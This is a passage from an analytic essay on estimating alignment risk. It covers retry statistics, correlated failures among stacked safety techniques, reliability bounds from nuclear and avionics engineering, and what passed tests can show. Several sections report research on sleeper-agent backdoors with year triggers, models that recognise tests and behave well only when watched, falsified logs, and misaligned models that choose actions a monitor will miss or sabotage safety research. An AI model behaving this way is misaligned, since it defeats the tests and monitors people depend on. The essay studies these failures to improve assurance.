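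Suppose the easy and hard worlds are equally likely, and 20% of ideas work in the easy world and none in the hard one, so the average is still 10%. In the easy world, 18% of attempts produce an aligned model that passes (0.2 × 0.9) and 8% produce a misaligned model that passes (0.8 × 0.1), so 26% pass and 74% fail. In the hard world, 10% pass, all of them misaligned, and 90% fail.

If the very first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is 0.18/(0.26 + 0.10), or 50%, the same as before. (The two worlds are equally likely, so their probabilities cancel.) If k models fail before one passes, each world also has to account for the k failures:

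P(aligned | first pass after k failures) = 0.18 × 0.74ᵏ / (0.26 × 0.74ᵏ + 0.10 × 0.90ᵏ).

| Failures so far | Credence in the easy world | Chance that the next model is aligned, before testing it | The same chance if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 45% | 9% | 47% |
| 5 | 27% | 5.5% | 34% |
| 10 | 12% | 2.5% | 19% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.4% | 3% |

Each failure is evidence that the developers are in the hard world, because failure is more likely there (90%) than in the easy one (74%). It doesn't make the remaining ideas any worse. Each failure multiplies the odds of the hard world by 0.90/0.74, or about 1.22, so ten failures multiply them by about seven. A model that then passes the test is probably misaligned and passed by chance, even though the test is as accurate as before.

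Developers who keep trying until something passes end up with an aligned model about 35% of the time. In the easy world, 18 of every 26 passes (69%) are genuine, and in the hard world none are, which averages to just under 35%. The figure is below 50% because a first-time pass is evidence of the easy world, whereas developers who never give up eventually get a pass in either world.

Giving up can therefore be worthwhile. If the developers decide in advance to stop after five attempts, they have a 41% chance of ending up with no model. But if they get one, it has a 45% chance of being aligned, and the overall risk of ending up with a misaligned model falls from 65% to 32%.

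The correlation between attempts in this example is only 0.11. Other beliefs with the same 10% average give very different results:

| Belief about how many ideas work | Correlation | Aligned if the first model passes | Aligned if the first pass comes after five failures | Aligned if developers retry until a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| certainly 10% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| equally likely to be 20% or none | 0.11 | 50% | 34% | 35% |
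| 1 chance in 8 that 80% work, otherwise none | 0.78 | 50% | 0.2% | 12% |
| 1 chance in 10 that all work, otherwise none | 1 | 50% | 0.002% | 10% |

The differences between these beliefs don't matter to someone who sees a single model pass, but they determine whether retrying is a good plan. In the last row, retrying until a model passes doesn't change the chance of alignment, because the attempts don't vary and there is nothing to select from.

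The same reasoning applies when developers retrain one recipe with new seeds instead of trying a list of ideas. Runs of one recipe differ in some respects, so a new seed can help with a weakness that varies between runs. If the first few seeds all fail in the same way, a shared cause becomes more likely, and the developers should change something other than the seed.

### How hard is alignment?

The division into easy and hard worlds is a crude version of a real dispute about how hard alignment is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger uses a scale of difficulty that includes building a steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, an unsolved problem in theoretical computer science. He thinks alignment would be about as hard as building a steam engine if developers only had to train away faults that tests can easily detect, and he expects they would succeed.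 But he thinks it could still be as hard as Apollo.

Hubinger considered the models of late 2025 pretty well aligned. He doesn't take this as much evidence against the harder levels, because the difficulties he expects had not yet arrived. People could still understand what the models were doing by reading the transcripts, and the misaligned ones were bad at hiding it. By Bayes' rule, if these models were as likely to behave well at the harder levels as at the easier ones, their good behaviour doesn't change the odds of either.

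His own estimates show how the right kind of trial can change a probability. In early 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that scaling up pretraining would lead to catastrophic misalignment by itself. He gave 10–15% to reinforcement learning bringing out a misaligned persona, and 20–25% to training on long-term, real-world tasks producing agents that seek power. By November 2025 he had lowered the figure for pretraining to 1–5%, since pretrained models had grown much larger without becoming agents with goals of their own. Developers had done little training on long-term tasks, so there had been hardly any trials of the danger he rated most likely.

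A commenter replied that alignment is easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls. The commenter argued that no new model will be so far ahead of the others that its failure is final, and that each aligned model can help supervise the next, slightly smarter one. Hubinger agreed that a single model is unlikely to be able to take over the world directly, but he worried that a misaligned model could sabotage safety research and align its successor with itself.

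In both accounts, each generation's outcome depends on the one before. If the chain starts with an aligned model, as the commenter believes it has, this dependence helps later attempts succeed. If a misaligned model gets through, it becomes a shared cause of later failures, and training a successor is no longer an independent attempt. Hubinger expects the capability gap between each model and its supervisor to widen, while another commenter argued that it looks roughly constant on measures built from benchmark scores. A wider gap would make past successes a poorer guide to the next attempt.

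Learning from failures also requires noticing them. Hubinger therefore calls for research on "one-shotting alignment", which means designing a training process that people can trust even if they can't reliably evaluate the resulting model. Evaluation seems to be getting harder. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, summarising an Axios report, says the most advanced internal systems reportedly give deceptive explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. People could disagree in this way about the same failures if they give different credences to the easy world.

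### Repeating the whole process in simulation

Developers could learn more about whether a technique works by repeating the training process where failure does no harm. Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, proposed a way to do this in *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (2025). He defines an alignment process as the code people write to produce an aligned model, as opposed to the model's weights. He would run this code in many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data and simulated people. A short program in each environment would define failure, which could be anything from unfair decisions to an AI taking control.

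If the environments are random draws from some distribution, a process that never fails in a large sample will probably fail rarely in new draws from the same distribution. Kalai left out the details of the theorem, but the basic calculation is the probability of an unbroken run of successes. A process that fails in 1% of environments has a chance of 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, of getting through 299 without a failure.

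The guarantee covers a process that developers chose before seeing the results. Suppose they test ten processes, each of which fails in 1% of environments. The chance that at least one completes 299 runs without a failure is about 40%. Developers who try many processes and keep the one that passes therefore need to allow for the number of attempts by running each process more times. With ten processes, about 530 runs each would bring the chance back below 5%.

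Kalai's method could reveal things that tests of a finished model miss. A simulation can run until a disaster happens, which nobody can allow in reality, and its programmers can define the disaster directly instead of looking for warning signs. Running several seeds in each environment would also distinguish failures caused by chance in training from failures specific to particular environments. This would help developers decide whether to retrain with a new seed or change the training recipe.

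If every simulated world leaves out the feature that would make a technique fail in the real one, thousands of successful runs won't expose the problem. Kalai stresses that the real world has to be a plausible draw from the distribution of simulated worlds, and that the simulators might be too strict or too simple. Hundreds of full-scale training runs would also be too expensive, so the simulated models would have to be much smaller than the one that matters, and a technique that fails only in very capable models would pass every time. Kalai hopes that a broad range of simulations would at least catch more problems than a single attempt to imitate reality, which gives no guarantee if it is wrong.

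Companies already do something more modest. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. The smaller runs cost a fraction as much and can expose a flaw that appears at every scale, but they can't rule out one that appears only at the largest.

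### When another attempt is worth its cost

A developer who will use the next model if it passes the test, and nothing otherwise, should make another attempt if

P(passes and is aligned) × B > P(passes and is misaligned) × H + C,

where B is the benefit of using an aligned model, H is the harm from using a misaligned one and C is the cost of the attempt. The developer has to recalculate both probabilities after each failure.

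Suppose an aligned model that passes the test brings a benefit of $10 billion, a misaligned one that passes does $4 billion of harm, and each attempt costs $300 million. With the test from the thought experiment, a first attempt has a 9% chance of each outcome. Its expected value before costs is 0.09 × $10 billion − 0.09 × $4 billion, or $540 million. This is more than the $300 million cost, so the attempt is worth making.

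If the developer knows that 10% of ideas work and that they succeed independently, the next attempt is worth $540 million however many have failed, and the developer should continue until an idea passes. If the easy and hard worlds start out equally likely, the value of the next attempt falls to about $360 million after two failures and $270 million after three, so the developer should stop after the third. If either all ideas work or none does, the next attempt isn't worth its cost after one failure. The chance of a later success doesn't justify continuing, because each further failure lowers the value of the next attempt.

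In the example with easy and hard worlds, the developer should stop after seven failures even if further attempts took no time or money. By then, a model that passes is so likely to be misaligned that using it would do more harm than good on average.

These limits apply to further attempts of the same kind. A new approach that is less exposed to the causes of the earlier failures can be much more likely to succeed, which may justify a higher cost. An attempt can also be worth making for what developers learn from it. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that developers with a good test and many retries should use them to identify and drop bad ideas, instead of retrying until a model passes by luck. The value of that knowledge belongs on the left side of the inequality, and it is greatest for small, cheap runs whose models nobody intends to use.

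Suppose a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe whose harm is a thousand times the benefit of an aligned one. Using a model that has passed the test then makes sense only if the chance that it is aligned is above about 99.9%. If that chance was 10% before the test, aligned models must pass about 9,000 times as often as misaligned ones. In the thought experiment, they pass only nine times as often, and more attempts can't make up for the weaker test. The developer would need a far better test, or techniques that are far more likely to work in the first place.

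## Combining several techniques

When no single technique is reliable enough, developers can apply several to the same model. If each would be enough on its own to keep the model safe, a disaster requires all of them to fail at once. Safety engineers call this defence in depth, and often compare the protections to slices of Swiss cheese, where every slice has holes but an accident gets through only if the holes line up. OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles.

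In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, which is far safer than relying on one technique that fails with probability 0.01. But if the failures are perfectly correlated, meaning each technique fails exactly when the others do, the probability that all ten fail is still 0.1, and using ten techniques gives no more protection than using one.

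### When failure probabilities multiply

Multiplying the failure probabilities makes sense only if the techniques are backups for each other. If one technique stops a model from helping to build weapons and another stops it from scheming, a failure of either can cause a disaster. If each has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 19%, so adding techniques of this kind doesn't push the total risk below 10%.

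For two techniques that do back each other up, this formula always holds:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

Multiplying the overall failure rates of A and B gives the chance that both fail only if A's failure doesn't change B's chance of failing. Suppose A fails in 10% of cases. B also fails in 10% of all cases, but in 60% of the cases where A fails, which testing B by itself would not reveal. The chance that both fail is then 6%, not 1%.

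Two techniques can fail independently or together, whether each one's probability is a failure rate or uncertainty about whether it works. Suppose they fail independently, each with a 10% chance, so there is a 1% chance that both fail. If the 10% is a rate over training runs, a developer who trains 100 models with both techniques has a 63% chance of getting at least one model on which both fail. If the 10% is uncertainty about whether each technique works at all, there is a 1% chance that all 100 models are unprotected and a 99% chance that none is.

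Correlation also affects which technique is worth adding. Suppose a developer's current technique fails 10% of the time. Adding one that fails only 5% of the time, but only when the current one also fails, lowers the overall risk of failure to 5%. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, independently, lowers it to 3%. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances to a more dependable one that fails in the same circumstances as the rest.

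### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques to see how far their weaknesses overlap:

- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** rewards a model for answers that human raters prefer.
- **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF)** replaces some or all of the raters with an AI model that follows written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation** trains a strong model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that it will do better than its teacher.
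- **Debate** has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and rewards the winner.
- **Representation engineering** finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person split hard tasks into easier ones for AI assistants, then trains a better assistant on the combined results.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own.

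They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They chose seven failure modes from the literature that could affect many kinds of technique, and assessed all 49 combinations of technique and failure mode, arguing from how each technique works and from published results. For example, collusion between AI systems can't undermine RLHF because only humans give the feedback, but under RLAIF the model in training might collude with the model that scores it.

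| Condition | Techniques exposed to it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | all except Scientist AI | |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Deceptive alignment appears early and strongly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| Something triggers emergent misalignment | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
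| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Developers can't or won't accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | debate |

Dangerous generalisation is the most widely shared weakness, affecting six of the seven techniques. The three techniques that need the fewest resources, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, have almost the same weaknesses. RLHF is vulnerable to five conditions, and the other two are vulnerable to the same five plus collusion. By this count, a developer who adds both to RLHF gains no protection against any of those five conditions.

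Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses, but both have large practical drawbacks. A Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to break down every task. Debate and representation engineering have smaller practical drawbacks, and together they would cover almost everything in the table, so Dung and Mai suggest more research on combining them.

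Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. They ran no experiments and assigned no probabilities. Two techniques vulnerable to the same condition might still fail on different occasions when it occurs, so the table shows where failures could coincide but not how often they would.

Some of the table's entries are also debatable. It marks iterated amplification as not exposed to deception or collusion, but according to the accompanying text, its models may be prone to both. The table also marks both debate and representation engineering as exposed to dangerous generalisation, but the discussion of these two techniques doesn't include it among their shared weaknesses.

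There is some experimental evidence that standard techniques can fail together. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues worked with models that had a backdoor, meaning they misbehaved only when a prompt contained a particular trigger. Combining RLHF, training on examples of good behaviour and training against adversarial prompts did not remove the backdoor. A likely reason is that all three correct only behaviour that appears during training, and the misbehaviour did not appear without the trigger.

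Some techniques can't be combined. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering all fit the usual approach, in which a model gains most of its abilities in pretraining. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns abilities and alignment together, and Scientist AI needs a new design. Dung and Mai therefore also see value in keeping techniques in reserve, so that developers can switch if one kind of failure becomes common.

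### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers face this problem in N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, in which several teams write a program from the same specification and the finished system compares their results. With three versions, a two-out-of-three vote gives the right answer as long as no two versions fail on the same input. The cost of writing everything several times kept the method mostly within safety-critical industries. People are experimenting with it again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

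The method relies on separate teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in the 1980s and later defended their experiment in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version processed the same million randomly generated cases. Individually, the programs did well, with six never failing and the worst failing in fewer than 1% of cases.

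Two or more versions failed in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if the versions had failed independently. One program failed in 323 cases, and a program from the other university also failed in all of them. If programs with those failure rates had failed independently, they probably would never have failed on the same case.

Some teams had misunderstood the same thing. One way to check whether three points lie on a straight line is to measure the angle they form at one of the points and see whether it is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer checked for only one of those angles.

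Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, provided a mathematical framework for such coincidences. Its central idea is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the difficulty of an input, the fraction of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on it. Two programs written separately both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over inputs gives

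P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ),

which is the formula for two trials with an unknown success rate, except that the average is over inputs instead of a person's beliefs. Unless every input is equally hard, the variance is positive and the programs fail together more often than the product of their failure rates suggests.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each hard input makes a tenth of programs fail, and that no program fails on an easy one. A typical program then fails on one input in 1,000. Two programs both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000. Squaring the failure rate of a single program would give one in a million, which is too low because when one program fails, the input must be hard, so the other has a 10% chance of failing too.

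Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to teams that use different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so each method has its own difficulty, θA or θB. The variance becomes a covariance, which measures how far the two difficulties rise and fall together:

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

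Choosing methods that tend to fail on different inputs lowers the covariance. In theory it could even be negative, which would make two programs safer together than if they failed independently. But Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, say they know of no way to claim this with high confidence for a particular system.

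The same model suggests why RLHF and RLAIF might fail together. Results that are too complicated for human raters to judge may also be too complicated for an AI evaluator.

Diversity is still useful. Littlewood and Rushby point out that Knight and Leveson's experiments showed considerable benefits on average, and that Airbus flight-control systems with diverse software have flown for many years with apparently no critical failure. But engineers can't calculate the reliability of a particular system by multiplying the failure rates of its parts.

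### Multiplying a rate by a doubt

Littlewood and Rushby found an exception at the Sizewell B reactor, where a simple backup that might be perfect supports the main protection software. The main software was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modeling software design diversity* that regulators later accepted one in 1,000, after an analysis found that the risk would still be tolerable.

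Call the main system channel A and the backup channel B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. (The argument leaves out ordinary hardware breakdowns, which engineers understand better.) It then runs as follows:

1. The reactor is in danger only if both channels fail on the same demand.
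2. If B is perfect, this can't happen.
3. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever A does.
4. The probability of a system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
5. B's imperfection is a fact about its whole design and is the same for every demand. It gives no information about whether the next demand is one that A will get wrong.

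For known values of pA and pB, the two events in step 4 are therefore independent, and

P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ pA × pB.

*Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains step 5 with two urns. One urn has a ball for each demand the reactor might make, and the black balls are the demands A gets wrong. The other has a ball for each program B's developers might have written, and the black balls are the faulty programs. Drawing a ball from one urn has no effect on the draw from the other.

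Multiplying two failure rates doesn't work in the same way, because both would concern the same demand. If A fails on a demand, that demand is probably hard, so B is more likely to fail on it too. Littlewood and Rushby's bound avoids this problem because step 3 already assumes the most extreme dependence possible, but this may make the bound much higher than the true risk.

With pA = 0.001 and pB = 0.01, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. This figure is an average over two situations. There is a 99% chance that B is perfect and the system never fails, and a 1% chance that the system fails on up to one demand in 1,000. The chance that the system ever fails is therefore at most 1%, however long the reactor runs. If each demand instead carried an independent risk of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 demands would be about 9.5%.

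### Where dependence returns

The bound assumes that pA and pB are known. In practice, assessors have only beliefs about the two numbers, and one discovery can change both. If A fails in testing, for instance, they may start to wonder whether its developers misunderstood what the reactor requires. B's developers could have made the same mistake. The average of the product is then

E[pA × pB] = E[pA] × E[pB] + Cov(pA, pB).

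Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the developers understood the requirements:

| Situation | Credence | pA | pB | pA × pB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements understood | 99% | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.0000025 |
| Requirements misunderstood | 1% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Average | | about 0.001 | about 0.01 | about 0.00025 |

Multiplying the averages gives one failure in 100,000 demands, but averaging the products gives about one in 4,000, 25 times as high. Almost all of the higher rate comes from the situation to which the assessor gives only 1% credence.

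People find it very hard to say how far their beliefs about two such numbers depend on each other. Littlewood and Rushby therefore suggest setting aside a probability C for faults that both channels share, and assuming that the system is certain to fail if such a fault exists. If C covers all the dependence between the assessor's beliefs, the probability of failure is at most

C + (1 − C) × PA × PB,

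where PA and PB are the assessor's average estimates of pA and pB if there is no shared fault. With C = 0.00001, PA = 0.001 and PB = 0.01, the total is about 2 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby consider these numbers plausible for a well-designed system, though they give them only as an illustration.

If engineers improve both channels until PA and PB are each 0.0001, the product falls to one in 100 million, but the total is still about one in 100,000 because of C. British assessors often reject any claimed failure probability below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, however good the evidence. Littlewood and Rushby interpret these "claim limits" as an allowance for doubts that never fully go away.

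An incident in 2005 shows what a shared fault can look like. Two of the four engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the aircraft relied on whichever one appeared healthier. That computer generated the right commands but couldn't send them.

A separate device also monitored the fuel, but the warning system ignored that device's alarm unless both computers had failed. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby trace both the pumping failure and the missing alarm to the same mistaken idea of when a computer is working properly.

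Littlewood and Povyakalo developed methods for assessors who can describe their beliefs about each channel separately but not how those beliefs are related. One method adds a standard deviation to each average before multiplying. In the example with misunderstood requirements, this gives about 0.0059 × 0.059, or 0.00035, which is safely above the correct 0.00025.

Another method multiplies the claimed bounds on the failure rates and adds the doubts about them. If an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 0.00001 and 95% confident that pB is below 0.01, they can be at least 90% confident that the system's failure rate is below one in ten million. But these beliefs only guarantee an average failure rate below about 5%, because the two 5% doubts might be about the same situation, and the assessor hasn't ruled out that A always fails and B is useless in it. If the assessor can also rule out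 a pA above 0.001 and a pB above 0.1, the guaranteed average falls to about one in 100,000. Knowing how high the failure rates could be in the doubtful cases can therefore be more useful than being slightly more confident that those cases won't arise.

### Almost perfect

Perfection is hard to support with tests, because a long series of successes could come either from a perfect program or from one that very rarely fails. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace it with quasi-perfection, which means that the failure rate is below some very small number ε. If pB is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

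P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB.

The new term allows for the rare failures of a quasi-perfect channel, and setting ε to zero recovers the original bound. How small ε must be depends on how often people will use the system. A reactor that needs its protection system about twice a year for 50 years will make around 100 demands on it, so an ε of about one in 10,000 gives a 99% chance of no failure over the reactor's lifetime.

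Zhao and colleagues illustrate the advantage with an assessor who starts with little confidence that a channel is perfect. They set ε at one in a million. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the worst-case probability that the channel is not perfect is about 76%, and the worst-case probability that it is not quasi-perfect is about 74%. After ten million such tests, the first probability is still 76%, but the second has fallen to about 0.01%.

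### Could an alignment technique be perfect?

Someone who is 90% confident that a technique works, and thinks it will always fail otherwise, has in effect put its probability of imperfection at 10%. The epistemic reading therefore seems to supply the probability that Littlewood and Rushby's bound requires. If a developer combines the technique with a monitor that misses 1% of harmful actions, harm occurs only when the technique has failed and the monitor misses the harmful action. The bound then gives a risk of 0.1% for each occasion on which a misaligned model would act harmfully.

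But step 5 of the argument may not hold for AI models. At Sizewell B, a fault in the backup does not affect which emergencies occur. A misaligned model chooses its own actions, and a capable one might choose those the monitor is likely to miss. The calculation should therefore use the monitor's miss rate against a model that is actually misaligned. If that rate is 50% rather than the 1% measured in tests, the risk is 5% per occasion. The miss rate is also uncertain, and discovering that models are better at deception than expected would increase both the estimated miss rate and the doubt about the technique.

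A claim that a system is perfect also needs support. At Sizewell B, that claim was plausible only for the simple backup system, and a large language model is far harder to analyse than the main system's software. RLHF and similar techniques have well-known failures, so developers can claim at most a low failure rate for them. If developers combine two such techniques, the probability that both fail on the same case once again depends on the covariance between how hard cases are for one technique and how hard they are for the other.

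A nearly perfect technique doesn't help much if a single bad response could be disastrous. A model that gives a billion responses would need a failure rate of about one in 100 billion to have a 99% chance of never failing.

Simple mechanisms with a narrow purpose are better candidates. For instance, engineers could thoroughly check a few lines of code meant to stop an AI agent from making payments above a fixed limit. But the code would protect only against large payments, and only if the agent had no other way to move money.

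Of the techniques Dung and Mai compared, Scientist AI comes closest to a claim of this kind. A system without goals has no hidden goals to pursue, whatever anyone asks it. But Dung and Mai warn that goals might emerge in any sufficiently capable system, and even a chatbot without goals could manipulate people or help someone with bad intentions. Until someone builds Scientist AI, its probability of imperfection could be large.

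Littlewood and Rushby point out that even a valid proof of correctness wouldn't guarantee perfection, because the specification used in the proof could be wrong. Dung and Mai make a similar point about alignment. A formal definition of safety might be too narrow to rule out every catastrophe, and a provably safe system might perform so poorly that nobody uses it.

### One false assumption

Most of the techniques in Dung and Mai's table assume that a model which learns to behave well in training will go on behaving well in new situations. Suppose a developer stacks several techniques that all depend on this assumption and all fail if it is false. Each has a 10% chance of failing overall, and if the assumption is true, they fail independently. The chance that all of them fail is then:

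| Number of techniques | Assumption certainly true | 1% chance that it is false | 5% chance that it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1% | 5% |

Even a 1% chance that the assumption is false makes the failure of all ten techniques 100 million times more likely than the simple product. After the third technique, adding more techniques that rely on the assumption makes almost no difference. One technique that doesn't rely on it would halve the remaining risk, even if it worked only half the time.

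Developers may not know which assumptions their techniques share, so they could borrow the idea of a claim limit. A developer who can't honestly put the chance of an unnoticed shared flaw below 1% shouldn't claim a total risk below 1%, however many techniques they combine.

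## What evidence can change

A developer who can't rule out a shared flaw can still gather evidence about it by testing the model, watching it in use or studying other models. How much a good result reduces their doubt depends on what they were unsure about.

### A hundred passed tests

A developer who is certain that a model has a 10% chance of failing each test, independently of the others, learns nothing about the next test from a pass. Few people are that certain. At that failure rate, the chance of a hundred passes in a row is only about 1 in 38,000, so seeing them would make almost anyone doubt the 10%.

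If the rate is unknown, each pass shifts belief towards higher success rates. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic rule for someone who starts with no idea of the rate and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally credible. After s successes in n trials,

P(next trial succeeds) = (s + 1)/(n + 2).

After 100 passes out of 100, this gives a 101/102 chance that the next test passes, so the chance that it fails is just under 1%. With the same starting belief, the chance that the next m tests all pass after n passes and no failures is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 100 passes, that is about 50% for another hundred tests and about 0.01% for a million. A hundred passes are therefore good evidence about the next response, but they give almost no reason to expect a million responses without a failure.

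Now suppose that the technique either works, so that the model never fails, or has a systematic flaw. The developer starts with a doubt d that it is flawed, and a flawed model fails each test with probability f. By Bayes' rule, the doubt left after n passes is

d(1 − f)ⁿ / (1 − d + d(1 − f)ⁿ).

With a 10% doubt and a flawed model that fails 5% of tests, a hundred passes leave a doubt of about 0.07%. A sound model was certain to pass them all, while a flawed one had only a 0.6% chance. The result is very different if a flawed model rarely fails under test conditions:

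| Chance that a flawed model fails a test | Doubt after 100 passes | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.0005% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 0.0005% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If a flawed model always fails in 5% of scenarios and never in the others, running ten scenarios ten times each gives only ten chances to catch it. The doubt then falls to about 6%, not the 0.07% that the formula gives for 100 independent tests.

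Usually nobody knows how often a flawed model would fail a test. Suppose the 10% doubt consists of a 9% chance of a flaw that shows up in one test out of 20 and a 1% chance of a flaw that never shows up. After 100 passes, the total doubt is about 1.2%, and almost all of it is about the hidden flaw. Another thousand passes would reduce it only to 1.1%. The hidden flaw is now slightly more probable than it was at the start, because a model with that flaw is as likely to pass as a sound one, so the passes are evidence against only the other flaw.

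Passing tests can even raise the total doubt about a model. If a sound model would fail 1% of tests by mistake, while a model that hides its aims would recognise every test and deliberately pass, then a hundred passes in a row would raise the probability that the model is hiding its aims from 10% to 23%.

### Failures tied to a condition

A flawed model can pass every test if it fails only under a condition the tests don't include. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built such models, with backdoors, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). The trigger could look harmless. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of the current year in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

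Training against adversarial prompts failed to remove these backdoors. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this training sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers. The models then looked safer in evaluations but kept the harmful behaviour.

A tester who suspects that dates matter could include a triggering year in 5% of the test prompts. If a flawed model always misbehaves when it sees the trigger, its failure rate on the test rises from 0 to 5%. A hundred passes then reduce the probability that the model is flawed from 10% to 0.07%, whereas a hundred passes without the trigger would leave it at 10%. But somebody has to think of the condition first. *Sleeper Agents* doesn't show how often training produces hidden conditions by itself, because the researchers trained them in deliberately.

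A model's belief that someone is checking is a condition that could arise without anyone planting it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied how often the company's o3 model stepped outside a task's scenario to reason about grading or oversight, which they call metagaming. During part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model voiced a suspicion that it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero in tests of ability, although metagaming in the broader sense became more common there too.

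One of the alignment tests strongly pushes the model towards a goal and checks whether it will falsify a log to avoid a penalty. A late version from this stage of training misbehaved in 95.2% of attempts, and the version that OpenAI deployed did so in 0.7%. Visible metagaming also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that the model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or that it may have learned to keep its metagaming out of its written reasoning.

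The measured failure rate would fall under either explanation, so we can't tell from the fall which is right. Someone might give 90% credence to a genuine improvement and 10% to a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being watched, and otherwise misbehaves as often as before. Their expected failure rate for unwatched use would be 0.9 × 0.7% + 0.1 × 95.2%, or about 10%. That is more than 14 times the measured rate, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely explanation.

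A model that notices a test can still fail it, because it can guess wrongly what the test rewards, or guess correctly and do something else. The late version of o3 metagamed in more than half of the log tests and still failed nearly all of them. In another test, where a high score would lead to an unwelcome consequence for the model, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% between that version and the deployed one, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

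Still, a model's recognising a test can change the result. In an earlier study of training against scheming, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that o3's remarks about being in an alignment test influenced how often it misbehaved. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that the study's alignment training carried over to new situations significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. A sharp fall in the measured rate of misbehaviour is therefore weaker evidence that a technique works if the model could tell which situations the developers were measuring.

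How often models think about oversight may also differ between tests and real use. Manual review of samples confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. These rates come from different models, so they aren't directly comparable with the test results or with each other. But if models think about oversight far more often in tests than in real use, their behaviour in tests is a poorer guide to their behaviour in use.

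The same tests can also give weaker evidence about a later version of a model. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compared two releases of an open model with the same base model and training data. The later release, which had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, mentioned roughly twice as often that it might be in a test. The paper cites work by AISI and the company Goodfire which found that this kind of awareness inflates safety scores. If both releases got the same safety score, the later one's score would deserve less trust.

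### A record without failures

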